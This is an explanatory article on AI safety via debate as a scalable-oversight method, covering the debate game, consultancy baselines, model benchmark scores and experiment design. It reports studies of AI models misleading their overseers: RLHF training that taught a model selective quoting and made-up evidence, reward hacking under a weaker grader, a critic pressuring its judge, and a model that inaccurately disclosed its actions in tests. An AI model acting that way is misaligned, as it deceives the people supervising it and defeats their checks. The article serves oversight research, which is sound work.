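# Language models as debaters: whether they answer and argue well enough for debate to beat direct question answering

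## What debate is for, and why it needs capable debaters

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever checks their work. Two systems argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which of them is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one of several responses to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to a system whose abilities exceed those of the person giving it.

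OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that announced the paper, compares debate to a trial in which a juror who could never run a DNA test may still be able to tell which of two expert witnesses has the better argument. But if neither witness spots the flaw in a piece of evidence, the jury never hears about it. Debate between machines has the same weakness. In 2018, no language model could argue well enough for anyone to try such a debate.

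### The game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, so each debater tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, says Alaska. A judge who hears only this answer can't tell whether there is a better place. The other debater, Bob, says Bali, which is warmer, and takes the lead. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind, and resigns.

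The judge in this story didn't have to think of passports, and never heard about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. The paper describes all possible points and replies as a huge tree, with a single debate as one path down it. When both sides argue as well as they can, the path they take is evidence about the paths they didn't take. Similarly, an amateur at the board game Go who sees one game between two professionals can tell that the winner is probably the better player, even if the amateur can't evaluate a single move. This reasoning assumes that both debaters are strong. If Alice doesn't think of the passport, Bob wins with Bali whether or not the judge can get there.

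The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the authors hope that two debaters playing their best strategies will both tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that ordinary training methods can bring models close to that point. They support this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, in which ideal debaters let a limited judge settle far harder problems than it could solve or check alone. But they say experiments are needed to find out whether the claim holds for real judges and real questions.

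In the original game, both debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to lie. Most later experiments instead assign the debaters opposite answers, so one of them always has to defend a false answer.

### A way of training models

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train a model, not as a procedure to run each time someone asks a question. The model repeatedly debates a copy of itself and gets a reward when it wins. If lies tend to lose, the model should drift towards opening with answers that survive attack. Once it does that reliably, the debate is no longer needed, and they say the trained model can stop after step 2 and simply answer.

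Beth Barnes, a researcher who worked on debate, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that someone who ran a single debate would have no particular reason to believe the resulting answer. The hope is that training a model to win over a long period makes it give correct answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton take the same view in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 post about experiments at Google DeepMind. One model proposes a solution, a second attacks it, and at deployment they keep only the proposer's first response. They compare the attacker to a highly motivated defense attorney and don't much mind if it lies, so long as the proposer learns to give correct solutions.

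Training a large model this way is expensive, so most experiments instruct existing models to debate and count how often the judge picks the right answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used this method and explained its limitation. In theory, debate gives accurate supervision only once training has converged, so debates between fixed models are a stand-in for debates between trained ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) still used this method, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters, three turns each and no training.

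This stand-in could make debate look weaker or safer than it is. A model that hasn't been trained to debate may argue worse than it could, but it also hasn't had the chance to learn which tricks work on the judge. A published sketch of a debate-based safety case, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists among its research, starts from the claim that the agent "has become good at the debate game". Tests on fixed models can suggest how far a model is from that point, but they can't show that training would get it there.

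### Why not just believe the stronger model?

A judge can't rely on a model's answer just because the model knows more than the judge does. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "unreliable expert" for one that has access to the truth but may not report it. Ordinary training can produce such a model by accident. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters can't tell a true answer from a false one, they reward whatever sounds true.

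In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used human feedback to train a small model, with seven billion parameters, to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. People had three minutes, with the passage in front of them, to decide whether the model was right. After the training, they approved its answers more often, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points depending on the reward used, but its accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the experiment. The model had learned habits such as quoting selectively and making up evidence. On programming problems, where people had ten minutes and could run the code, their error rate in judging the answers rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

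A small model and hurried readers may exaggerate the effect, but it also appears in stronger models. In the full paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a much more capable model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition mathematics, with a weaker model assigning the reward. When the solver faced no opponent, its reward kept climbing while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The problem is not limited to exam questions. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) relays a report that GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done in some internal tests.

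Michael and colleagues introduced a laboratory version of this predicament, called *consultancy*, as a baseline for debate. One model argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions, but nobody argues back. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, a deliberately harsh imitation of feedback training, since a real assistant may well be right more often. In *open consultancy* the model picks the answer itself, which is closer to everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. In 2024 experiments by Kenton, Siegel and their co-authors, judges in open consultancy found the consultant equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one.

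### Too weak to try

The 2018 paper aimed for debates in ordinary language with human judges, but it said that dialogue models "remain far from human performance", and OpenAI's post called the language modeling of the day insufficient for the task. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* notes that this was the year before GPT-2. The paper therefore used a game that involved no language.

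The game used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image, while the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One player had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one, and both declared their digit at the start. They then took turns revealing single pixels, six in all, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The judge had been trained on sets of six random pixels, and it identified the right digit from such a set 59.4% of the time. After a debate, it chose the honest player's digit on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

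Some of that jump comes from the rules. With random pixels the judge chose among ten digits, while in the debate it chose between two, although the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to work. Without the opening declaration, and with any wrong guess out of ten counted as a win for the liar, the six-pixel result fell to 74.4%. That is still 15 points better than random pixels, so having an honest player choose half of the pixels did help the judge.

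But the experiment provides almost no evidence about debaters' competence. The players were search programs that tried ten thousand continuations before each move, with full access to the judge, so they played very well by construction. They also revealed pixels, which can't be false, so nobody had to notice false statements as someone must when debaters argue in sentences.

The game also made a substitution that many later experiments adopted. The authors had no machine that reasoned better than its judge across the board, so they gave the players information the judge couldn't see. In their words, they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". This creates an *information gap*, where the debaters can see evidence, such as an image or a story, that the judge cannot. In a *capability gap*, everyone sees the same material, but the debaters are better at working with it. Carro and colleagues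 created a capability gap by choosing a debater that outscores its model judges on standard benchmarks. In Quanta's article, Irving asked of such experiments, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" That question is worth asking about any debate result. Across an information gap, a debater can help a great deal by quoting the right line. Across a capability gap, there may be no such line, and the debater has to explain its reasoning clearly enough for a judge who couldn't have produced it to follow.

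A year after the digit game, Irving and Askell still judged natural-language debate "well beyond the capabilities of present AI systems" (*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, 2019). They suggested that two people meanwhile debate in place of the machines before a human judge, so that researchers could at least learn whether people judge well enough. They suspected that debate might help judges above some level of ability and harm those below it. In 2022, Irving was still "building up towards" debate (AXRP, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*).

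Michael and colleagues then compared debate with consultancy, using both humans and GPT-4 to argue. When humans argued, many of them from New York University's debate team, judges did clearly better with debate. When GPT-4 argued, there was no difference. Michael and colleagues suspected that debate hadn't helped because GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at arguing or at deceiving, or because they hadn't found the right prompt.

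### Three abilities

A model needs at least three abilities to be good enough at debate. It has to give a good answer, argue for it in a way the judge can use, and find what is wrong with the other side's answer. There is decent evidence that a model with the first ability does not always have the other two.

Irving and Askell tried a few informal debates on theoretical computer science, with debaters who knew the subject. In one, the lay judge sided with the liar because of a simple misunderstanding about what the question meant. The honest debater knew the answer but didn't realize what the judge was thinking, and so never cleared it up. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

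Finding flaws is a separate skill. Alice can be right about Alaska and still lose because she doesn't think of passports. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues collected, 46% of the judges' mistakes came in cases where the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds something similar for models on code and logic problems. Debate improved on consultancy only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Three of the five pairs of models met that condition. For the other two, adding a critic made no difference to the verdicts.

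Winning a debate does not prove that a debater has any of these abilities. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that their trained critic pointed out specific mistakes, but also wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that the judge reject the solution for its catastrophic flaws. A debater can get better at pressuring the judge in this way without getting better at mathematics.

### What debate has to beat

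The alternative to debate is *direct question answering*, which means answering without a debate. The term is ambiguous about who answers, and this matters a lot.

It may be the judge alone, who sees the question and the candidate answers and picks one. If debate can't improve on that, the judge has learned nothing useful from the debaters. Or it may be the debater alone: ask the stronger model and take its word. That is usually a much higher bar. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, show how far apart the two can be. On questions about a story that the judge couldn't read, model judges were right 48% of the time alone and 76% of the time after a debate. A model with the story in front of it scored 92.5%, which is roughly what asking a debater directly would have given. So debate beat the judge alone by a wide margin and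 lost to the debater alone by a fairly wide one. (The digit game has no debater-alone figure worth comparing, since the experimenters assigned the honest player the right answer.)

For debate to be more accurate than the debater answering alone, an opponent has to catch mistakes that the stronger model would otherwise have made, and the judge has to recognize the catch without being talked out of too many correct answers. Debate also uses more computation than direct answering. These drawbacks don't settle the matter in favor of asking the strong model directly, because researchers can measure debater-alone accuracy only on questions whose answers they know, and usually with a model that has no reason to mislead them. Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, where a supervisor can't tell whether the model is giving its best answer or the one most likely to win approval.

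## Measuring how well current models answer questions unaided

During 2026, several standard tests became *saturated*, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the differences between them are mostly noise. On some kinds of question, debate now has hardly any room to improve on debater-alone accuracy. On other kinds, the best models still fail on at least a quarter of the questions, and they often give a wrong answer when they should admit they don't know.

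### Reading a long text

QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles several thousand words long. It was the obvious reading test when researchers began running debates between language models. The paper that introduced it reported 93.5% accuracy for humans and 55.4% for the best model of the time. By 2024, the model that read the story in Khan and colleagues' experiments was about as accurate as a careful person.

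Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind includes QuALITY in the headline results for its newest models. They test much longer inputs instead. In GraphWalks, a model reads a description of a network and has to list the points it would reach by following links from a starting point. On versions running from 256,000 to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Google DeepMind reports 96.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, and 71.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 96.3% on a different test, which requires picking the right one of eight near-identical passages in a text of half a million to a million tokens. OpenAI's previous model scored 73.8% on that test.

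These tests measure how well models find things, which is easier than understanding a document well enough to work from it. GDP.pdf tests the harder skill by setting tasks on long professional documents and grading each answer against a list of criteria. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a report from a company that runs its own tests of models, Astra met every criterion on only 31% of attempts, up from 27% for its predecessor. One omission fails the whole attempt, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that Astra misread the document. Omissions still matter in a debate, because an opponent would look for them.

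### Science and expert questions

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. The questions are meant to be too hard for clever people outside the field to answer by searching the web, and they were tested on such people with web access. The human scores below come from LabIndex, a site that catalogs benchmarks, Astra's comes from Artificial Analysis, and the Gemma models' come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*. The Gemma models are small open models that an experimenter might pick as weak judges.

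| Who answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 84.3% |
| Experts, on the Diamond questions | 81.3% |
| Experts with PhDs, on the full GPQA set | 65% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 58.6% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 43.4% |
| Skilled non-experts with web access, on the full set | 34% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

LLM Reference's *GPQA* lists a slightly higher score, 96.4%, from the research institute Epoch AI's October 2026 run of Gemini 4 Argon. The test has 198 questions, each worth about half a percentage point, so the two models are effectively tied. Astra missed about seven questions, fewer than the sixteen or so that would be invalid if Epoch AI's estimate of about 8%, relayed by LabIndex, is right. At this level, a model's remaining mistakes reflect flaws in the questions as much as limits in the model. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* now marks the test as archived,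 and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its main index in September for the same reason.

Humanity's Last Exam is more specialized. It has 2,500 questions with short, definite answers, 41% of them in mathematics, according to the University of Sydney (2026). One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Nobody could answer more than a fraction of the exam, and it has no human score to compare with the models' scores.

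Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the best result, 74.2%, for the model of that name, released in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%. Both models had tools, which usually means web search and the ability to run code. Tools seem to help a good deal. OpenAI's comparison gives another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, 63.6% with tools, while independent testing cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* put it at 53%. A debater without tools may therefore be a weaker expert than its published score suggests.

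### Short facts, and admitting ignorance

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, tests whether models can answer short factual questions from memory. Some of its reference answers were wrong, and it favored certain topics. Google DeepMind's benchmarks include a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions, SimpleQA Verified. The most informative current results come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a larger test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A human reference score would mean little here, since nobody knows the answers across so many fields.

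Ordinary grading gives zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. AA-Omniscience subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and wrong 40% of the time scores 20, while one that is right 50% of the time and otherwise declines to answer scores 50. A separate figure, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. A rate of 50% means that when the model fails to give the right answer, it gives a false one half the time and otherwise declines or gives a partly correct answer. It doesn't mean that half of all the model's answers are false.

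On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54 to Fable's 46. The published figures imply that, out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets 68 right and 22 wrong, and leaves 10 unanswered or half answered, while Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong, and leaves 36. So when Fable 5.1 commits to an answer, it is wrong about one time in four, compared with about one in fourteen for Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

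Models have improved a lot on this test in a short time. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it that November, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The best score in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a deeplearning.ai report on a slightly later round, was 13. Carbon scored 54 on a harder version, from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that most models could answer.

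Better models don't always abstain more. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor's net score by 7 points, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. When Claude Fable 5.1 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempted an answer on 72.6% of the questions it didn't get right, up from 63.6% for Fable 5, and the extra errors canceled out its extra knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate, however, fell to 51% from its predecessor's 92%. OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark also shows a large drop between the same two models, from 12.2% to 4.2%. Because the levels differ so much between benchmarks, a hallucination rate means little without its definition.

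Abstention matters for debate because many debate formats don't permit it. Carbon admitted ignorance, fully or in part, on about a third of the questions, but it couldn't do so if an experimenter assigned it an answer to defend. A judge who asks Carbon directly learns when it doesn't know, whereas one who watches two copies of Carbon defend assigned answers may hear a confident case for each.

### Mathematics

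FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, and Tier 4, its hardest part, contains research-level problems. Each problem has one definite answer, such as a number, which a script can check. There is no standard human score. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, solved six problems, or 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a later model reached a record 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier. Models quickly exceeded the estimate in an earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*.

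Astra has also been used on a question whose answer wasn't already known. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart, and then lowered that bound to 240. OpenAI announced a proof, found with Astra's help, that lowers it to 186. Mathematicians can check the proof, so they can accept the result regardless of how often Astra is right in general.

### What the scores leave out

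A model may score well on a test because it saw the questions in training. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the held-back problems, the opposite of what we would expect if OpenAI's access had helped. On the easier tiers it did better on the problems OpenAI has, 52% against 42%. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. AA-Omniscience offers a stronger check. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average. So leaked questions don't explain the scores on that test, but they could still affect scores on tests that have no private questions.

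Errors in a benchmark's answer key limit the accuracy a model can score, however capable it is. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of FrontierMath problems when it wrote its analysis, and assumed an error rate of 10% to be safe. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that most of the benchmarks available as sources of debate questions were either saturated or noisily labeled.

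Safety filters also distort scores. Anthropic's newest models pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to an older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond when the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable refused. When refusals counted as failures, Fable scored 56%. Opus 4.8 would have written part of a biology debate set up with Fable 5, perhaps without the experimenter noticing.

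Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model is well calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Scale AI, which helped to create Humanity's Last Exam, has models state their confidence and measures how far it departs from their accuracy. In the first rounds, most models had calibration errors above 70% because they were sure of nearly all their answers, and nearly all were wrong. Newer models are right far more often, but Fable 5.1's habit of answering when it doesn't know suggests that the problem has shrunk but not gone away. A judge who takes a debater's confident tone as evidence will make the same mistakes as the debater.

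A model also has more chances to make something up in a long conversation than when answering a short question with one answer. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, which starts from 950 questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and follows each with two more. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the test, produced false information in about 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without. On the research questions, web search cut references to sources that don't exist from 38.6% to 7%. Claims that the cited source doesn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, so they remained much more common. These models are from around the start of 2026, and current ones probably do better, but the pattern is worrying for debate. A judge can easily check that a paper exists, but has to read it to check that it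 supports the claim. A judge with no time to do that depends on the opponent to have read it.

Many important questions have no agreed answer. Test makers grade responses to these by listing what a good response should contain and having a model check for each item. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test of this kind, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%, with an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, as the grader. On LifeSciBench, which covers biology, it scored 60.3%, barely above its predecessor's 59.9%. These scores measure agreement with the list, so a good point that isn't on it earns no credit. Even a decent list is hard to make for creative writing or experimental design, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* names both as areas where models lag.

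### Which questions still have a gap

Debate needs a debater that often answers correctly and a judge that can't tell whether the answer is right. If both are nearly always right, debate has little to correct. This is already true on GPQA Diamond when the judge is a frontier model, and it is becoming true on puzzles. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, because it was among the hardest tests with checkable answers. The debaters in that paper solved a little over 60% of the puzzles, but by November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

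An experimenter can always restore the gap by choosing a weaker judge. On the same list, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, scores 61.3%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scores 1.9%. Using a weaker judge is a reasonable way to study debate, but it doesn't show that anyone needs debate for such puzzles, because in practice a supervisor would use the strongest judge they had reason to trust.

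Debate is also unnecessary where a machine can check the answer. Software can check a proof written in a formal language, and tests can check a program. But the script that grades FrontierMath compares a model's answer with one the problem's author already knew, so it can't help with a new problem. And tests catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for.

Astra answers about 96% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly, while skilled non-experts with web access got 34% on the full GPQA set. Debate could help such a judge a great deal. Someone willing to accept Astra's answers would gain almost nothing, because even a perfect debate could correct only about seven of them, and some of those may already be right but marked wrong. Experiments on these questions can therefore show that debate helps people judge answers, but not that it beats asking the strongest models directly.

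Humanity's Last Exam leaves more room for debate to improve on direct answers. The best model gets about a quarter of the questions wrong, and most judges would not know how to answer most of them. Many of the questions also require reasoning, and an opposing debater can find a bad step in it.

The most accurate model fails to give the right answer to 32% of the AA-Omniscience questions, so in principle debate has just as much room to improve factual recall, but it looks less promising there. If a model can't recall a date or the name of a drug, a second copy of it probably can't either, and there is no chain of reasoning to inspect. An opponent with a search tool would help, but so would giving the tool to the first model. A model that abstains when it can't recall the answer may be more useful than either.

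Debate is probably most promising for legal research, medical guidance, and long reports on stacks of documents, the kinds of work that HalluHard and GDP.pdf imitate. The model usually has more relevant information than the person reading its answer, and its mistakes are in details that the reader won't check and no program can check. An opponent can point to the page that the answer misquotes. But researchers also have the least reliable answer keys for these questions, so they can't easily tell whether the judge chose the correct side.

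## Choosing the questions and the comparisons

To test debate, researchers need questions that they can answer but the judge can't. They also have to decide what to compare debate with, and that choice can make the same debates look like a success or a failure.

### What makes a good test question

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell list nine things to look for in a test question. Five of them determine whether a debate can show anything at all:

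1. **The truth is known.** The experimenters know the right answer without relying on the debate.
2. **A false answer is plausible.** If the judge can dismiss it at once, the honest debater wins however poor the judge is.
3. **The debaters know more than the judge.** Otherwise it would be enough to ask the judge.
4. **No short proof exists.** If one debater can prove its answer within the length limit, the exchange of arguments doesn't matter.
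5. **The judge can check some facts.** It may recognize them as true on seeing them, or be able to look them up.

They also want plenty of questions and no "tells", such as a liar's tone of voice. Ideally the tasks would be realistic, and some would involve known human biases.

A guessing game that Irving and Askell tried informally with people meets all five conditions. Two players see a photo of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see. One tells the truth about the animal and the other lies. They can draw rectangles to show the judge where things are, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel, the only part of the debate that can't be a lie. In their example, one player points out a dog's floppy ear, and the other says it is a cat's pointed ear sticking out from behind some bricks. The first replies that there would then be an edge in one small area. That area is all one color, and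 the liar resigns. Fully proving which animal is in the photo would take a huge list of pixels, but one pixel can settle a narrow enough dispute.

The game is still flawed because a judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is easy for an honest person and hard for a human liar. A machine might lie fluently at any speed, so the honest players' good record may not hold when machines play.

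One possible question is whether a gamble with a 40% chance of $1 and a 60% chance of $3 pays more on average than a certain $2. The honest debater can settle this by writing 0.4 × $1 + 0.6 × $3 = $2.20, so the question fails the fourth condition. A question about a coin flip that only the debaters saw fails the fifth, because the judge has nothing to check.

Finding enough good questions takes a lot of filtering. Michael and colleagues started from the QuALITY reading test and kept questions that most people got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story and everyone got right with unlimited time. They then dropped questions that a sentence or two of the story could settle. The wrong answer in each debate was the option that earlier readers had most often marked as the best distractor. The stories were fiction, so the judges couldn't rely on general knowledge. In 91% of debates, they began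 within five percentage points of 50/50 between the two answers.

Whether a question is suitable also depends on the judge. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of claims about little-known developments in science and technology. Before any debate, the people who later judged debates on these claims picked the true one 41.3% of the time, while the model Gemini 3 Flash was right 92.9% of the time. The claims are therefore a reasonable test of debate with human judges but a poor one with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, because debate could barely raise its accuracy.

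Even the first condition is hard to meet. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that they gave up on three datasets because too many of the official answers were wrong. Wrong labels are especially harmful in debate because a critic who finds a real error, and a judge who believes the critic, both lose credit if the answer key has the same error.

### Setting up the debate

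**Two choices or open answers.** With two candidate answers, guessing is right half the time and scoring is simple. But somebody has to supply the wrong answer, and a weak one makes the judge's job easy. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments picked the wrong answer at random from the incorrect options, which is a less demanding test than using the most convincing one. With open answers, a model writes its own solution and the judge accepts or rejects it, which is closer to how people use models. But the share of correct answers then depends on the model, which complicates scoring. Open answers can also make judging harder. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiments, the judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning, so even after spotting a bad step it still had to work out whether the answer was right.

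**Assigned or chosen sides.** Assigning opposite sides guarantees a disagreement and gives both answers the same chance of being right. But current models are trained to be honest and can argue half-heartedly for answers they think are wrong. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. Letting models choose sides avoids this, but two good models will often agree, leaving nothing to debate. A compromise is to let one debater choose and make the other oppose it. Elasky and his co-authors instead allow the critic to agree with the solution. Julian Michael, who ran the earlier debates between people, objected in a comment on their post that this is no longer adversarial and amounts to a more complicated grader. His objection is reasonable if the aim is to learn what happens when a model tries to mislead the judge, because a cooperative critic doesn't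 try to do that.

**Simultaneous or alternating turns.** If debaters alternate, only the second speaker can answer the other's final argument. Carro and colleagues had both sides write at the same time because earlier work had found that judges could favor whoever spoke second. Each side then has to wait a round to reply. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings followed by alternating turns. They also hid each speech until both were ready, since the liar often took longer to write. The choice may not matter much for models, as the 2024 experiments found no significant difference between the two styles.

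**Swapped order.** Model judges often prefer an answer because it comes first, or because it comes second. If the correct answer always came first, a judge that preferred the first answer would look accurate. Khan and colleagues therefore had the judge read each debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped, and averaged the two results. This doubles the amount of judging. Kenton and colleagues found that swapping didn't significantly change average accuracy, so placing the correct answer at random is probably enough.

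**Number of rounds.** Khan and colleagues used three rounds so that a debater could state a case, attack the other side's and defend its own. However, their model judges did best after one or two rounds, and a weaker judge got clearly worse after the second. Human judges may need more rounds. In a third of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped too early, either after a single round or right after changing their mind.

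The judge should read about the same amount of text in each condition, because model judges favor longer arguments. Khan and colleagues capped every transcript at 900 words, which gave a lone consultant 300 words per turn and each debater 150.

### The ladder of comparisons

We can interpret a debate accuracy of 74% only if we know what the judge, or the debater, would have scored without the debate. The table orders the comparisons from those that give the judge the least help to those that place the most trust in the stronger model.

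| Condition | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge answers without help | What the judge knows or can work out |
| Judge shown an answer | The judge sees the stronger model's solution and accepts or rejects it | How well the judge can check a solution |
| Consultancy | One model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time | How well the judge resists a one-sided case |
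| Open consultancy | One model argues for the answer it chose | How well the judge does with an ordinary assistant |
| Debate | A second model opposes or assesses the first | What the second model adds |
| Debater alone | The stronger model answers and nobody checks | What people would get by trusting it |

Accuracy doesn't always rise from one row to the next, because a persuasive consultant arguing for a false answer can leave the judge less accurate than with no help.

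The comparison in the second row is easy to forget. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, it is the closest match to ordinary training with AI feedback, where a model grades a solution without seeing any arguments about it. If debate beats the judge alone but not the judge shown a solution, the improvement came from showing the judge a solution.

Some experimenters replace the first row with a measurement inside the debate. Carro and colleagues asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate to see who changed their mind and in which direction. Gains measured this way are harder to compare when the groups start at different accuracies. Their debate group started at 41.3%, below chance, and their consultancy group at 51.3%. Judges who start below 50% can improve just by becoming less sure of a wrong belief, so the debate group's rise to 57.6% probably overstates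 how much its judges learned about the truth.

The most informative baseline depends on the gap between debaters and judge. When the debaters have information the judge lacks, a judge alone can do little better than guess, and Khan and colleagues recommend consultancy as the baseline. When the debaters are more capable than the judge, the paper recommends the judge alone, with room to reason step by step. Neither comparison shows whether debate beats the debater answering alone, so every experiment that can measure the debater's own accuracy should report it.

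Elasky and his co-authors tested whether debate's extra computation explained their gains on programming problems by giving the judge two independent consultants instead of one, and debate still did better. The equivalent check for the debater answering alone is to sample several answers with the same total computation as the debate and take a majority vote.

### The objection to assigned consultancy

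Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant's side at random, partly so that consultancy would start from the same 50/50 odds as a debate. But a judge who believes everything the consultant says is then right half the time, however good the model is. In open consultancy, where the model chooses its own side, the same judge would be right 90% of the time if the model chose the right answer 90% of the time. So debate can easily beat assigned consultancy without improving on what people already get from an assistant.

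Fabien Roger raised this objection in a 2024 post, *Open consultancy*, and urged researchers to let the consultant choose its answer. This could work even with a model that would otherwise mislead us if, as Roger assumes, training rewards the model for convincing the judge and the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood. The model then has to pick the truth to earn the reward. In Roger's version, people use the answer the model picks rather than the judge's verdict.

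Roger argues that this can even beat debate. Suppose true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any one argument varies widely and unpredictably. In a debate, the judge compares two noisy impressions and picks the right side only slightly more than half the time. The open consultant can't predict the noise, so its best policy is to always argue for the truth.

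One commenter on the post rejected the assumption that truth has this advantage when nobody argues back. A model can write a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational, and another that it is irrational. A judge may accept whichever case they hear alone, but has to choose after hearing both. Roger agreed that debate will probably work better with very capable models, but thought only experiments could show when this starts to matter.

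A researcher who had worked on the assigned version defended it in another reply. He argued that a judge who knows a model is right 90% of the time can score 90% by deferring to the model, without supervising it. Starting from even odds makes it easier to see how much the judge learns from the exchange. He also thought the fair comparison for open consultancy was a debate in which the models choose their answers too.

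Assigned consultancy is useful for studying deception because it shows how a judge copes with a determined liar. It can't show that debate is worth using, because no one would choose an adviser who is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses open consultancy for this reason. Even Kenton and colleagues, whose debates beat assigned consultancy on every kind of task, conceded that assigned consultancy was probably a weak baseline.

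### Scoring the verdicts

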